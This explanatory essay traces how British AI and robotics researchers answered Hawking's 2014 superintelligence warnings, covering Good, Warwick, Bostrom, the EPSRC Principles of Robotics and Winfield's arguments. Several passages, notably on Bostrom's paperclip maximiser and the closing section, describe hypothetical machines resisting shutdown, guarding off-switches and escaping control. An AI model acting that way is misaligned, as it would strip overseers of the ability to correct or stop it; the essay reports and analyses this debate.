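# How British AI and robotics researchers answered Stephen Hawking's warnings about superintelligence

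## Hawking's 2014 warnings and the terms of the debate

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a theoretical physicist at the University of Cambridge, known for his work on black holes and the popular book *A Brief History of Time*. In 2014 he warned twice that artificial intelligence (AI) could end humanity, first in a spring article with three other scientists and then in a December interview with the BBC. British AI and robotics researchers disagreed about how to answer him. Roboticists Alan Winfield of Bristol and Noel Sharkey of Sheffield thought the ethics of present-day robots and weapons were more urgent. Murray Shanahan, an AI researcher at Imperial College London, thought work on the distant danger should begin immediately. The dispute has since continued in British ethics codes, technical standards and parliamentary inquiries.

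### The article with Russell, Tegmark and Wilczek

The film *Transcendence*, released in April 2014, prompted Hawking's first warning that year. In it, Johnny Depp plays a scientist whose mind ends up inside a computer. On 19 April the Huffington Post published a short article about the real prospects for such machines, and the British newspaper The Independent ran it on 1 May. Hawking wrote it with Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a widely used AI textbook, and two physicists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. Russell was the only one of the four who worked on AI.

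Hawking and his co-authors wrote in 2014 that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, and possibly the last. The nearest risk they described was autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. The next was an economic upheaval that would bring both great wealth and great dislocation. The most distant was machines that could outwit financial markets, out-invent scientists and manipulate political leaders. They argued that the short-term impact of AI depends on who controls it, and the long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

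A missile has an owner, and so does a program that replaces clerks. If either does harm, people can seek a remedy through a treaty, a court or a regulator. A machine that can outthink its owner might leave nobody able to apply one. The control problem, as researchers call it, is how to make a very capable machine do what people intend and remain correctable. The two kinds of question call for different experts, so people who had spent their careers on one were understandably slow to take an interest in the other.

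Still, Hawking had put his name to both. Anyone who later told him that autonomous weapons were the pressing matter was repeating the most immediate concern he had listed himself. The disagreement was over how much attention the most distant one should get.

Hawking and his co-authors compared superintelligence to an alien civilisation that sends word it will arrive in a few decades. Would we, they asked, just tell it to call when it got here? The comparison assumes the point in dispute. A message from space would establish that the visitors exist and roughly when they will land, and nobody had evidence of that kind about superintelligent machines in 2014. The comparison does show that a delay of decades is no reason to do nothing if the arrival is likely, but the sceptics disputed that it was likely.

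Hawking and his co-authors also complained that hardly anyone studied the problem seriously outside a few non-profit institutes, and they named four, two of them British. They had an interest in one of these, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. The centre's notice *Complacency in the face of AI risk* records that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark were all its advisers.

### The BBC interview

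The second warning reached far more people but was much less detailed. On 2 December 2014 Hawking appeared in London at the launch of a new communication system. He had a form of motor neurone disease that had left him almost entirely paralysed, and he chose characters on a screen by moving his cheek. Intel, which built the system, announced in *New Intel-Created System Offers Professor Stephen Hawking Ability to Better Communicate with the World* (2014) that it doubled his typing speed. Software from the British firm SwiftKey learned from his writing and predicted his next words, so he typed less than a fifth of the characters himself.

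Rory Cellan-Jones, the BBC's technology correspondent, explained that week in the BBC's *Does AI really threaten the future of the human race?* that he had asked about AI because of SwiftKey's part in the work. Hawking replied that the primitive forms of AI developed so far had proved very useful. He then gave the warning that made headlines, quoted in the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, that developing "full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". He said such a machine would take off on its own and redesign itself faster and faster, while people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete and "would be superseded".

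The Register's *Hawking* (2014) printed a slightly fuller wording. In it, Hawking used "I think" and "could" when he warned of the end of the human race, but he said without either hedge that AI *will* take off once humans develop it. So he treated extinction as a possibility and runaway self-improvement as more or less given, although the history of the self-improvement claim shows that it is the less secure of the two.

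The rest of the conversation covered the internet, terrorism and his synthetic voice. Reports of his answer on AI did not mention weapons and jobs, the near-term concerns in the spring article. Most of the public, and most of the researchers who began replying that week, encountered the long-term claim without them.

Hawking's warning consists of three claims: full AI is possible, it will improve itself at an increasing rate once it exists, and humans will lose the resulting competition. A critic can accept one of these claims and reject the next, as British critics did.

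### Whether full AI is possible

Hawking did not define "full artificial intelligence," which is not a technical term. The BBC took it to mean something that can match or surpass humans, but researchers use separate terms for the two.

Narrow AI is a system that is good at one kind of task, such as chess, translation or, in SwiftKey's case, word prediction. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine that can learn and do the range of intellectual tasks a person can. Superintelligence is a machine that far outperforms people at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats the world champion is still narrow AI because it can do nothing else. Hawking's warning depends on AGI being built first and then turning itself into superintelligence.

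Hawking argued from physics that AGI is possible. The spring article noted that no physical law stops anyone from arranging particles so that they compute better than those in a brain. In *LCFI Launch*, a speech at the opening of a research centre in Cambridge, Hawking (2016) said he saw no deep difference between what a brain and a computer can achieve, and concluded that computers can in theory emulate human intelligence and exceed it.

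If the premise is right, the conclusion follows, but it shows only that such a machine could exist, not whether, when or how anyone will build one. Some distinguished people reject the premise, among them the Oxford mathematician Roger Penrose, with whom Hawking had done some of his best-known work on black holes. Penrose holds that human understanding is not computation.

### Good's ultraintelligent machine

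The claim about self-improvement was nearly fifty years old. I. J. Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes at Bletchley Park with Alan Turing, defined an ultraintelligent machine in a 1965 paper as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. There would "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", and human intelligence would be left far behind. Good added that the ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control.

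The spring article credits Good by name. Luciano Floridi (2016), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, also linked Hawking to Good, but in order to dismiss them both. Floridi, then a philosopher at Oxford, called true AI utterly implausible and pointed to Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users had taught to praise Hitler within sixteen hours. Tay is good evidence about the chatbots of 2016 but has little bearing on what later machines could do.

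Floridi dated the fear to the 1960s, but Turing had voiced it in 1951, before Good added a mechanism. In *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, Wilks (2019) quotes Turing wondering where we would be if machines thought more intelligently than we do, even if we could switch them off "at strategic moments". In another passage from 1951, which Muehlhauser (2012) reproduces in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, Turing expected thinking machines to outstrip our "feeble powers" before long and at some stage to take control.

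Good shows that each machine could design a better one, but not how much better. Suppose the first redesign adds 50 per cent to a machine's ability, the next 25 per cent, and each later one half as much as the one before. Improvement never stops, yet the machine never gets beyond about 2.4 times its starting ability. If every redesign instead adds 50 per cent, ten rounds multiply the ability by nearly 58. Good's premises fit both cases. An explosion also requires that improvements do not become harder to find as the easy ones run out, and Hawking's "ever increasing rate" further requires each round to take less time than the one before. Whether these conditions hold depends on how research works, which does not follow from the definition of an ultraintelligent machine.

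Good was also much less gloomy than the people who later borrowed from him. His paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, opens by stating that human survival depends on the *early* construction of such a machine (Good 1965, Virginia Tech record). He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, which did not happen. He did better on the method, since he expected the machine to use vast artificial neural circuitry, and the leading AI systems of 2026 run on artificial neural networks.

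The American mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was more pessimistic. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) he argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The technological singularity is the supposed point after which self-improving machines make the human future unpredictable. People often use the term to mean the intelligence explosion, but it is better to distinguish that process from the singularity, which is a limit on what anyone can foresee.

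### Warwick and the competition with machines

Hawking's last claim, that humans could not compete, already had a vocal British advocate in Kevin Warwick, professor of cybernetics at the University of Reading. *Machines 'could take over planet'* (Connor, 1995) reported Warwick telling the British Association, which holds an annual science meeting, that a computer matching some human thinking abilities would exist within fifty years and that machines might begin to take over by the end of the twenty-first century. Warwick published his book *March of the Machines* in March 1997 and made his case in a newspaper article the next day.

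In *Come in humans, your time is up*, Warwick (1997) argued that humans dominate the earth through intelligence alone, since plenty of animals are faster and stronger. He predicted that machines would become more intelligent than humans and so dominate in turn. He argued that people could not simply switch them off, because an army that turned off its automatic defences would be open to attack, and too much already depended on the internet for anyone to turn it off. He ended by forecasting human slavery, human farms and perhaps human pets.

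The point about dependence is a good one, and it holds even if machines have no will of their own. But Warwick did not explain in the article why a machine would want to farm people. At the British Association he had reasoned that we treat less intelligent animals badly and cannot rely on robots to be kinder. However, people farm animals for food, and it would take a further argument to show that a computer would have a comparable motive. Hawking's word, "superseded", is vaguer and therefore easier to defend.

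British AI researchers had this quarrel with Warwick long before Hawking's 2014 warnings. In December 2000, Warwick was about to give the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures, a televised series for children. Colton (2000) protested in *Cyborg off his Christmas tree* on behalf of the committee of Britain's oldest and largest AI society, writing that Warwick was no spokesman for the field and that most AI researchers did not share his predictions. Colton said that AI researchers avoided predicting the long-term future and worked on automating particular tasks, such as proving theorems and finding protein structures.

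Colton offered no survey to support his remark about the majority and did not address Warwick's inference from intelligence to dominance. He objected that scientists should not tell the public stories that nobody can check. That is a reasonable standard, but a profession that refuses on principle to discuss the long term leaves the discussion to outsiders, in this case to Hawking, who in 2014 was the most famous scientist in the world.

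### Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and the two institutes

Nick Bostrom, a Swedish philosopher at Oxford, made a more careful case for the long-term worry in *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, published in 2014 between Hawking's two warnings. Sandberg (2024), a colleague of Bostrom's, recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that Bostrom had begun a general book on existential risk in 2009, but the chapter on AI grew beyond what he had planned and became *Superintelligence*.

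Bostrom defines an existential risk as a danger that could kill everyone or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. Warwick's human farms would plainly qualify, even though the farmed humans would survive. The University of Cambridge's page *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* mentions only risks to the existence of the species, which would exclude the farms.

In the interview *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2014) argues that a superintelligent machine could be dangerous without malice or appetite. He imagines one whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might eliminate people because they might switch it off, which would mean fewer paperclips, and it might also have a use for the atoms in their bodies. He says most final goals would have similar results if the machine were capable enough to achieve them fully. The task is therefore to find a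 truly beneficial goal and a way to build it into the first superintelligence, which nobody yet knew how to do. A machine that did not want to be switched off would foresee the attempt and take precautions.

The word "most" is the weak point in Bostrom's argument, because engineers do not pick a machine's goals at random from everything imaginable. A count of the possible goals is therefore little guide to the goals a real machine would have. Bostrom's case is much stronger if engineers cannot reliably give a machine the goal they intend. He was more cautious about timing than Good or Warwick. "Nobody knows," he answered, and cited a survey of AI experts whose median estimate was a 50 per cent chance of human-level machine intelligence by mid-century.

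He also said that his concern had nothing in particular to do with robotics, because the danger lay in a machine's mind rather than its body. A superintelligence without arms could persuade people to act for it. Several of Hawking's best-known British critics were roboticists, who knew well how clumsy real robots were. That clumsiness was a strong objection to Warwick's argument but a weak one to Bostrom's.

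Bostrom wrote the book at the Future of Humanity Institute, which he had founded at Oxford in 2005 to study big questions about humanity's future. The institute was initially set up for three years with only a few salaried researchers, and AI safety became one of its main subjects in about 2010. It closed on 16 April 2024. According to its closing statement, this was because Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and then decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts.

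Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal, set up the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012 with the philosopher Huw Price and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Hawking advised the centre, which covers biological and environmental dangers as well as AI. According to its *About us* page, its first postdoctoral researchers started in September 2015, so it had none when Hawking and his co-authors described it in spring 2014 as one of the few places doing serious research. In 2026 it was still running as one of three centres in Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity. Another is the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a ten-year, £10 million project that Hawking opened with a speech in October 2016. In that speech he again listed weapons and economic disruption among the dangers of AI, alongside a machine with a will of its own, and said he was very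 glad that someone had been listening.

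## The Principles of Robotics and British robot ethics before 2014

In September 2010, more than three years before Hawking's first warning, researchers in Britain drew up five ethical rules for people who design, sell and use robots. The Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a public research funder, published them online in 2011 as the Principles of Robotics. Alan Winfield, one of the drafters, recalls in Robohub's *Does AI pose a threat to society?* (2017) that the British Standards Institution invited him to join a working group on robot ethics in 2011, so the standard the group produced in 2016 did not begin as a reply to Hawking either.

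The Register (2008) reported Noel Sharkey's warning of a robot arms race. A two-day meeting of experts led to *The ethics of military robotics* (2013), a report by British Pugwash, the British arm of a scientists' disarmament movement.

### The 2009 killer-robot headline

Winfield opened the talk that Robohub printed by recalling a phone call one Friday in 2009 from a science journalist, he thought from the Sunday Times. The journalist asked whether he knew that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence was meeting to discuss robot ethics. Winfield did not, but he was not surprised. They agreed that scientists behaving responsibly made a rather dull story. That Sunday's headline was "Scientists fear revolt of killer robots", and Winfield spent the next couple of days explaining on the radio that scientists had no such fear.

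*Scientists Fear a Revolt by Killer Robots* (Arlidge, 2009) was only slightly less lurid than its headline. Arlidge wrote of a "secret meeting" in California and of scenarios from the *Terminator* films coming true, but his examples were military drones, armed border guards and computer viruses, which people had built to guard, kill or steal. He also reported that the scientists dismissed the singularity as fanciful. He quoted Winfield as saying that new robots would soon need tests like the clinical trials for new drugs, and used this call for safety testing to support the story of a robot uprising.

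However, Winfield's version makes the episode sound a little too dull. According to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), the researchers generally discounted highly centralised superintelligence but debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. The episode explains why a roboticist would distrust the next takeover story, but it isn't evidence about whether that story is true.

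Sharkey, by contrast, told *Times Higher Education* in 2009 ("Danger, danger") that he courted media attention because armed forces were using unmanned vehicles to kill.

### The retreat of September 2010

The research councils were nervous about the press too. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* (2016), Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist then at the University of Bath and another of the drafters, recalls that the EPSRC feared the British public would reject robots as it had rejected genetically modified food. Officials told the participants that this would severely threaten the economy. They also worried about people, whom Bryson does not name, who had been promoting fear of robots in the media.

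The EPSRC ran the retreat jointly with the Arts and Humanities Research Council (AHRC), and the guests came from both councils' fields. *Principles of robotics* (Boden, Bryson and colleagues, 2017) lists fourteen authors, including roboticists such as Winfield and Kerstin Dautenhahn, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden, the lawyer Lilian Edwards and the philosopher Tom Sorell. The group also included specialists in media and in performance, and Geoff Pegman from a Manchester robotics firm.

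Nobody had asked the academics for a document, but Bryson writes that they wanted something to show for their time and spent much of the last day writing one. The officials wanted the public to hear about safety. The academics added two demands, that the law should never treat a robot as a responsible party and that users should not be deceived about what robots can do. Both sides knew this would annoy some prominent colleagues.

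Seven messages to fellow roboticists accompany the rules, and some are openly about the field's reputation. One warns that bad practice could leave roboticists in the same position as scientists working on genetically modified crops, with nobody believing what they told the press. In another, the group promises to contact journalists who publish erroneous accounts. A document meant to win public confidence was unlikely to discuss at length how robots might escape control.

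### Asimov's laws and the five principles

Boden and colleagues began with the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which most readers already knew. Asimov's robots must not injure a human or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. They must obey human orders unless this breaks the first law, and they must protect themselves unless this breaks either of the others. Boden and colleagues objected that no robot could know all the ways a person might come to harm, and that even people misunderstand orders. Their main objection was that any law has to bind the humans who design and use robots, rather than the robots themselves, which are "simply tools of various kinds, albeit very special tools".

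Robot ethics is ethics for the people who make and use robots, while machine ethics tries to build robots that choose their own actions by ethical rules. Winfield has worked on both. *Towards an Ethical Robot* (Winfield, 2014) describes a robot that simulated the results of its possible actions and chose the one least dangerous to a human, much as Asimov's first law requires. A second robot played the human and walked towards an imaginary hole, and the ethical robot headed it off every time. When two "humans" approached the hole at once, the robot sometimes dithered between them, and it saved one in 16 of 33 runs, both in 3 and neither in 14. Asimov's law could be programmed in this very simple setting, but it did not settle which human to save. Winfield had deliberately given the robot no rule for choosing because he thought ethicists should write one.

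Under the first of the five principles, designers should not make robots solely or mainly to kill or harm people, except for national security. Because tools have many uses, and a farmer's gun can kill a person as well as vermin, the drafters restricted what designers may intend and did not try to ban every robot that could do harm. Most of those present had pacifist sympathies, according to Bryson. But armies already used robots as weapons, and the group concluded that nobody would take seriously a document that opened with a rule governments were openly breaking. The principle therefore does not cover military autonomous weapons, which Hawking and his co-authors would put first among their worries in 2014.

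Under the second principle, humans are the responsible agents and should design and operate robots to comply, as far as practicable, with existing law and fundamental rights, including privacy. The drafters imagined a care robot that watches a vulnerable person day and night and reports to a hospital. The monitoring could be medically useful but still intrude on the person's right to run their own life. They suggested keeping the data only for a limited time and fitting off-switches.

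The third principle treats robots as products, which makers should design using processes that assure safety and security. The drafters wanted robots to be tested before release, as toys and household appliances already are, including for resistance to hacking. Asimov's laws required robots to protect themselves, but the drafters deleted a phrase that would have let owners build in self-defence, such as an electric shock for thieves, because human safety matters more than the safety of a machine.

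The fourth principle, on deception, took the longest to word. Under it, makers should not use the illusion of emotions or intentions to exploit vulnerable users, and a robot's machine nature should be transparent. The worry was that once someone was attached to a robot pet, its manufacturer could claim that the pet had needs and charge for them. A robot may still seem intelligent, provided its user can find out what it really is.

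The last principle is that it should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot. Britain registers the people responsible for cars but not those responsible for cats and dogs, and the drafters thought cars were the better model. A register would help someone injured by a robot to get it stopped and, if they wish, seek compensation.

### Bryson's case against robot persons

Bryson had reached the idea behind these rules before the retreat. Her chapter *Robots Should Be Slaves* (Bryson, 2010) argues that a robot can be a useful servant without being a person, and that it would be wrong to let anyone think it is one. The title was bound to cause trouble, but she explains that by "slaves" she means servants one owns, not people one owns.

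Her reasons concern the effects on people. Time, money and affection are limited, so whatever someone gives to a robot companion is no longer available for other humans. Institutions face a worse temptation, because they can escape blame by shifting it to a robot. Her everyday example is an unstaffed railway station, where no one is there to apologise or call a taxi to the airport when the early Sunday train fails to stop. Her more serious example is the battlefield, where she sees no more reason to attribute moral agency to an autonomous gun than to a dishwasher.

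Bryson does not think an owner should be free to mistreat a robot that really was a person. She concludes that nobody should build such a robot, because owning a person is wrong. She thinks manufacturers should make robots to which their owners owe nothing, with mass-produced bodies and memories backed up elsewhere, so that no one would hesitate over whether to save a human or a robot from a burning building. Her argument holds even if machine minds are possible, but it depends on manufacturers being able to tell whether they have made one.

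Bryson repeated that robots are "servants we own" in *Ethics panel*, her slides for an international AI conference in 2013. The dispute reached a much larger audience in 2017, when a committee of the European Parliament backed a report that raised the possibility of "electronic persons". In *Thoughts on the EU's draft report on robotics* (Robohub, 2017), Winfield regretted that most news reports led with personhood and neglected the proposed code of conduct for roboticists.

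### The Sheffield workshop and its criticisms

The principles were formally reviewed in April 2016 at the annual convention of the AISB, the AI society whose committee had protested about Warwick's Christmas Lectures. Tony Prescott, a Sheffield professor who works on robots and psychology, chaired the review, and Winfield, Bryson and Sharkey helped to organise it. Prescott and Szollosy (2017) report in *Ethical principles of robotics* that the participants voted on fourteen proposed changes and reflections and adopted nine. They agreed unanimously that the principles needed amending through a thorough and inclusive process. The papers from the review appeared in the journal *Connection Science* in 2017 with the principles, whose wording had hardly changed since 2011.

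Prescott's own paper, *Robots are not just tools* (2017), examined most closely the claim that robots are tools. He accepts that most current robots are little more than that, but objects to the inference that they must always be so. Nobody has shown that emotion or intelligence has to be biological. He also doubts that transparency would work as the drafters hoped. In a 1944 experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, people who watched simple geometric shapes move around a screen described them as characters with motives, though nobody had hidden from them that they were looking at shapes.

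Bryson replied to both points. Every robot is made by people, and no future ability will change that. If AI somehow changed what it means to be a machine, telling users about the change would satisfy the rule on transparency. As for emotion, people are moved by fictional characters without being deceived about them, so a comforting robot probably doesn't need to deceive anyone either. Prescott, who declared an interest as a director of a company developing companion robots, makes nearly the same point about films. The two are closer on deception than the titles of their papers suggest, and they mostly disagree about whether "tool" is an adequate word for something a person can be fond of.

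Bryson's reply is weaker on mental capacities, because being manufactured doesn't determine whether a robot can suffer. Prescott worries that people who are certain robots are tools will not look for signs of suffering.

Michael Szollosy's *EPSRC Principles of Robotics* makes a different criticism, asking whether the rules defend an obsolete idea of the human and calling for a more flexible one. Bryson had already attributed both excessive sympathy for robots and unreasonable fear of them to uncertainty about what a human is. If she is right, a more flexible definition might make the confusion worse.

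Paula Boddington raised a more practical difficulty in *EPSRC principles of robotics* (2017), where she imagines a hospital robot that helps elderly patients to drink. It never spills or scalds, and the patients are better hydrated. Some then wet the bed, staff fit catheters, and patients who become incontinent in hospital seldom recover, so they need specialist places before they can leave. Others fall on the way to the toilet. The robot has worked perfectly, and it is hard to name the one person responsible. Boden and colleagues had allowed for shared liability and regarded the register only as a starting point. That answers the complaint about a single name, but not her larger point that replacing a nurse with a machine removes someone who might have noticed these problems.

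*Reflections on the EPSRC principles of robotics* criticises the rules for lacking a clear definition of a robot and for suiting present technology better than future technology. In *Legal vs. ethical obligations*, Müller (2017) wanted the rules to separate existing legal obligations from additional ethical ones.

Bryson defended leaving the text alone. She argued that policy should be harder to change than to make, and that only an equally serious effort by government and experts should replace the principles. This view suits a constitution better than a text that its drafters called a "living document" and wrote largely on the last day of a retreat.

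### A machine its makers no longer control

Prescott named Hawking and Bostrom in his paper and warned that people convinced robots are just tools might miss the early signs of a self-improving AI. This conflates whether a machine can feel, which bears on how people should treat it, with whether it can escape control, which depends on what it can do. Bostrom's paperclip maker needs no feelings to escape control, and it remains a manufactured artefact. Someone could therefore agree with Bryson that no robot is a person and still fear that one might escape control.

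The problem with the tool view is instead its claim that humans determine a robot's goals. The commentary on the second principle describes robots as designed to achieve goals that humans specify, and Bryson likewise writes that we determine their goals, if only indirectly, by specifying how they acquire their intelligence. But a company that trains a machine chooses only the training, and the machine may end up with goals that nobody chose. The company is still responsible for the result, as Bryson insists, but it may not be able to stop the machine.

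Under the Principles of Robotics, a company is to blame if its machine stops obeying it. The company cannot plead that the machine decided for itself, and it should never have released a product whose safety it could not assure. This liability is useful because a firm that expects to pay for its mistakes has a reason to be careful. But compensation requires a court that can still enforce its orders. The Principles of Robotics also envisages testing before a robot goes on the market, whereas a sufficiently capable machine might do its damage in the laboratory. Off-switches work on care robots because a care robot has no reason to guard the switch, but Bostrom expects a superintelligence to guard it.

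The principles also contain no method for making such a machine safe. Bryson wrote that their purpose was to advise on fitting robots into existing law, not to determine what is possible. People concerned with the longer term still found them useful. Boden and colleagues point out that Russell and Tegmark, two of Hawking's co-authors, cited them in a 2015 paper on research priorities for AI. Winfield wrote in August 2014 that the principles apply equally to AI systems. In the same article he agreed entirely with Bostrom that hardly anyone was working on the control problem, and counted himself among the few who were.

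## Alan Winfield's argument that a machine takeover is improbable

Winfield agreed with Bostrom that too few people worked on the control problem, but he thought a machine takeover unlikely. He gave his reasons in an Observer article of 10 August 2014, between Hawking's two warnings, headlined "Artificial intelligence will not turn into a Frankenstein's monster". The summary beneath the headline, preserved in an archived index of the Guardian's website, *Artificial intelligence (AI)* (2014), ended with the claim that we "can maintain control".

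Winfield had been more guarded. Later that month he posted his submitted text on his blog, with three notes. In the text he called the risk improbable but "not impossible". He thought people should be a little worried, or better, "cautious and prepared", but he objected to obsessive worry. Although the summary promised an argument that people could keep control of a superintelligence, he did not offer one.

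### The five ifs

For the danger to become real, Winfield wrote, a sequence of "big ifs" must all come true:

1. People build an AI equivalent to a human, or AGI.
2. The AGI acquires a full understanding of how it works.
3. It succeeds in improving itself and becomes a superintelligence.
4. The superintelligence starts to consume resources, by accident or out of malice.
5. People fail to pull the plug.

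Winfield gave no probabilities, so these figures are only illustrative. If each of the five steps has a 50 per cent chance, all five happen about 3 per cent of the time. If each has a 90 per cent chance, they all happen 59 per cent of the time. The number of steps is therefore weak evidence that a takeover is improbable.

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had made a similar point the previous autumn, in reply to another sceptic, David Sumpter. Haggstrom (2013), in *No nonsense*, pointed out that running a half marathon is many times harder than running its first 500 metres. Yet he had finished the Gothenburg race on all sixteen attempts, and he put his chance of finishing the next at 0.97, against 0.995 for the first 500 metres. One task can be far harder than another without being far less likely to succeed. Sumpter answered, fairly, that the sixteen races were what made the estimate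 possible. No such record exists for building a superintelligence. Häggström was agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion was likely, and thought only that its difficulty was not enough to show that it was improbable.

The multiplication also works only if the figure for each step is its probability once the earlier steps have happened, which may be much higher than its probability today. Suppose AGI has a 50 per cent chance, and each of the four later steps has a 90 per cent chance once the one before it has occurred. The total is then 33 per cent, more than ten times the figure for five even chances.

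There are reasons to expect some dependence between the steps. A machine that can redesign itself probably already understands a good deal about how it works. If Bostrom is right about how a superintelligence would treat resources and off-switches, the last two steps are very likely once the third has happened. Bostrom's argument is open to doubt, so one need not give the later steps a probability of 90 per cent, but Winfield gave no reason to give them a low one. His case depends on the first three steps, the only ones his notes cover.

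### Self-understanding and harder improvements

In the first note, Winfield argued that an AGI as capable as most humans would not know enough to reinvent itself. It would need all the knowledge of its designer, or more likely of the whole design team, plus an insight that the team had missed. He thought this "surely very unlikely".

This would be a good argument about a single machine with the abilities of an average person, but software can be copied, and a company that owns one such machine can run thousands. The requirement that the machine find an insight its designers missed is also easier to meet than it sounds. Design teams miss things in every product and find some of them in time for the next, so an AGI that equalled its designers would only have to find what they were about to find anyway.

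In the second note, Winfield saw no sound basis for assuming that even a very clever AGI could easily improve itself. He thought it more logical to suppose that each increase in intelligence would be harder than the last, "thus acting as a brake". Much research follows this pattern because people tend to find the easy gains first.

Winfield expected each round of improvement to bring a smaller gain than the one before. If the gains halve every round, the machine's ability soon levels off, as in the example set beside Good's argument. But ability can also grow without limit while the gains shrink. Suppose the first round adds 50 per cent, the second half of that first gain, the third a third of it, the fourth a quarter of it, and so on. The machine reaches 3.7 times its starting ability after ten rounds and about 11 times after a hundred.

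His premise also leaves out the growing ability of the designer. Suppose each round makes the machine 50 per cent more able, and so 50 per cent faster at its work, but needs 20 per cent more work than the last. If the first round takes a year, the second takes about ten months, and any number of later rounds fit within five years of the start, until some physical limit intervenes. If each round instead needs 80 per cent more work, the second takes over fourteen months and the tenth more than five years. Improvement gets harder in both cases, but it slows down only if difficulty rises faster than ability, as in the second.

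Winfield had no measurements of this, and in 2014 neither did anyone else. Häggström had called the return on investment in thinking a key and unresolved part of the problem. The history of computing gives Winfield some support. In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding points out that designing better computers already relies on calculations no human could make, and that the result has been continued growth rather than a sudden explosion. But people still did part of the work in every round of chip design, which limited the speed of the whole process, whereas the claim of an intelligence explosion is about what happens once people are no longer needed.

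### Privileging the hypothesis

Winfield accused those worried about superintelligence of "privileging the hypothesis", the fallacy of singling out one possibility for serious attention before any evidence favours it over the others. He asked readers to imagine being told to consider the invention of faster-than-light travel within a hundred years, and then hearing all the nightmares that could follow from its misuse. They would want to stop the research at once and forget about climate change. He thought the gulf between narrow AI and AGI was as wide as that between present space flight and faster-than-light travel. It might be wider, because physicists have candidate designs consistent with general relativity, whereas nobody has a theory of general intelligence.

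Winfield was right that a vivid description of a harm is no evidence that it will happen, and Hawking's comparison with an approaching alien fleet has this fault. But faster-than-light travel is a poor analogy for AI. In his own article, Winfield agreed with Bostrom that many people were "going hell for leather" to make superintelligent machines, and nobody was making a comparable effort to build a warp drive. Human brains also show that general intelligence is physically possible, whereas nothing has ever been observed to travel faster than light.

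A theory of intelligence is not strictly necessary, since evolution produced human intelligence without one. In a later book chapter, *On the simulation (and energy costs) of human intelligence*, Winfield accepted that evolving an AI inside a computer would avoid the problem of understanding how intelligence works. His objection was the amount of energy required. He guessed that simulating and testing one creature with a brain of human complexity would use about 0.1 exajoules (an exajoule is a billion billion joules). He multiplied this by a million, which he called very optimistic, to cover all the individuals, generations, species and failed runs. The total was 100,000 exajoules, or roughly two centuries of all human energy use at the 2010 rate. When Winfield (2019) posted the chapter on his blog, he concluded that energy requirements were likely to limit progress towards human-equivalent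 AI.

Winfield's estimate is crude, as he said, but it describes a serious obstacle for anyone who plans to repeat evolution from scratch. The companies that built the leading AI systems of 2026 instead trained neural networks on enormous quantities of human-written text, and so started from the products of human intelligence.

Another objection is that a takeover could be improbable, as Winfield says, and still be worth worrying about. A 3 per cent chance of killing eight billion people amounts, on average, to 240 million deaths, and people insure their houses against much less likely fires. But if this reasoning worked for any probability, however small, it would justify worrying about any imagined disaster that was terrible enough. Bostrom avoided this problem in *Taking Intelligent Machines Seriously*. He argued that the scenario deserved serious attention because there was a substantial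 probability of machines outsmarting humans within fifty years and the consequences would be immense. He and Winfield disagree about whether the probability is substantial, and that depends on the evidence for each step.

In practice their positions were closer than this suggests. Winfield complained that worry about superintelligence distracted people from climate change and bioterrorism. He favoured having a few more researchers work on the control problem, which would hardly have caused that distraction. He also thought that AI and robotics research might need ethical approval, as research on human subjects already does.

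### The robot with a consequence engine

Winfield's own work on control was the ethical robot he built with Christian Blum and Wenguo Liu. Its central component, which they called a consequence engine, was a simulator that ran alongside the robot's ordinary controller. Every half second it simulated about thirty possible next actions, each for ten seconds ahead, and predicted what would happen to the robot and to a second robot standing in for a human. A Robohub article likens the engine to a governor because it blocks actions it has scored as bad but does not choose what the robot does.

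Winfield and his colleagues explained the scoring with an example in which a robot and a human are both near a hole. A score of 0 means safe, 4 a low-speed collision and 10 a fall into the hole.

| Robot's action | Danger to robot | Danger to human |
|---|---|---|
| Turn left | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight ahead | 10 | 10 |
| Turn right | 4 | 4 |
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |

A robot programmed only for its own safety would turn left or stand still, and the human would fall. Under the ethical rule, if the human is equally safe whatever the robot does, the robot takes the action safest for itself. Otherwise it takes the action least dangerous to the human, so here it turns right, even though this causes a collision. The rule worked in every trial with real robots and one "human".

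With two "humans" in danger, the robot saved neither in 14 of 33 runs, although it had time to save one. Its engine started afresh every half second, without regard to its previous choice, so the robot could turn towards one "human", then the other, until it was too late to save either. In the other 19 runs it saved at least one by luck, because small differences in the robots' starting positions and times often made one "human" appear to be in danger first.

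This result shows a failure of control on a very small scale. The programmers wrote the rule they wanted and the robot followed it, but in 14 runs the outcome was one that nobody wanted. However, the experiment did not test the part of the control problem that worried Bostrom. The programmers had told the robot where the hole was, its simulator ran on a laptop beside the arena, and anyone could pick the robot up. If a far more capable machine used the same method to pursue a goal of its own, it could predict that a person was about to switch it off and prevent them from doing so.

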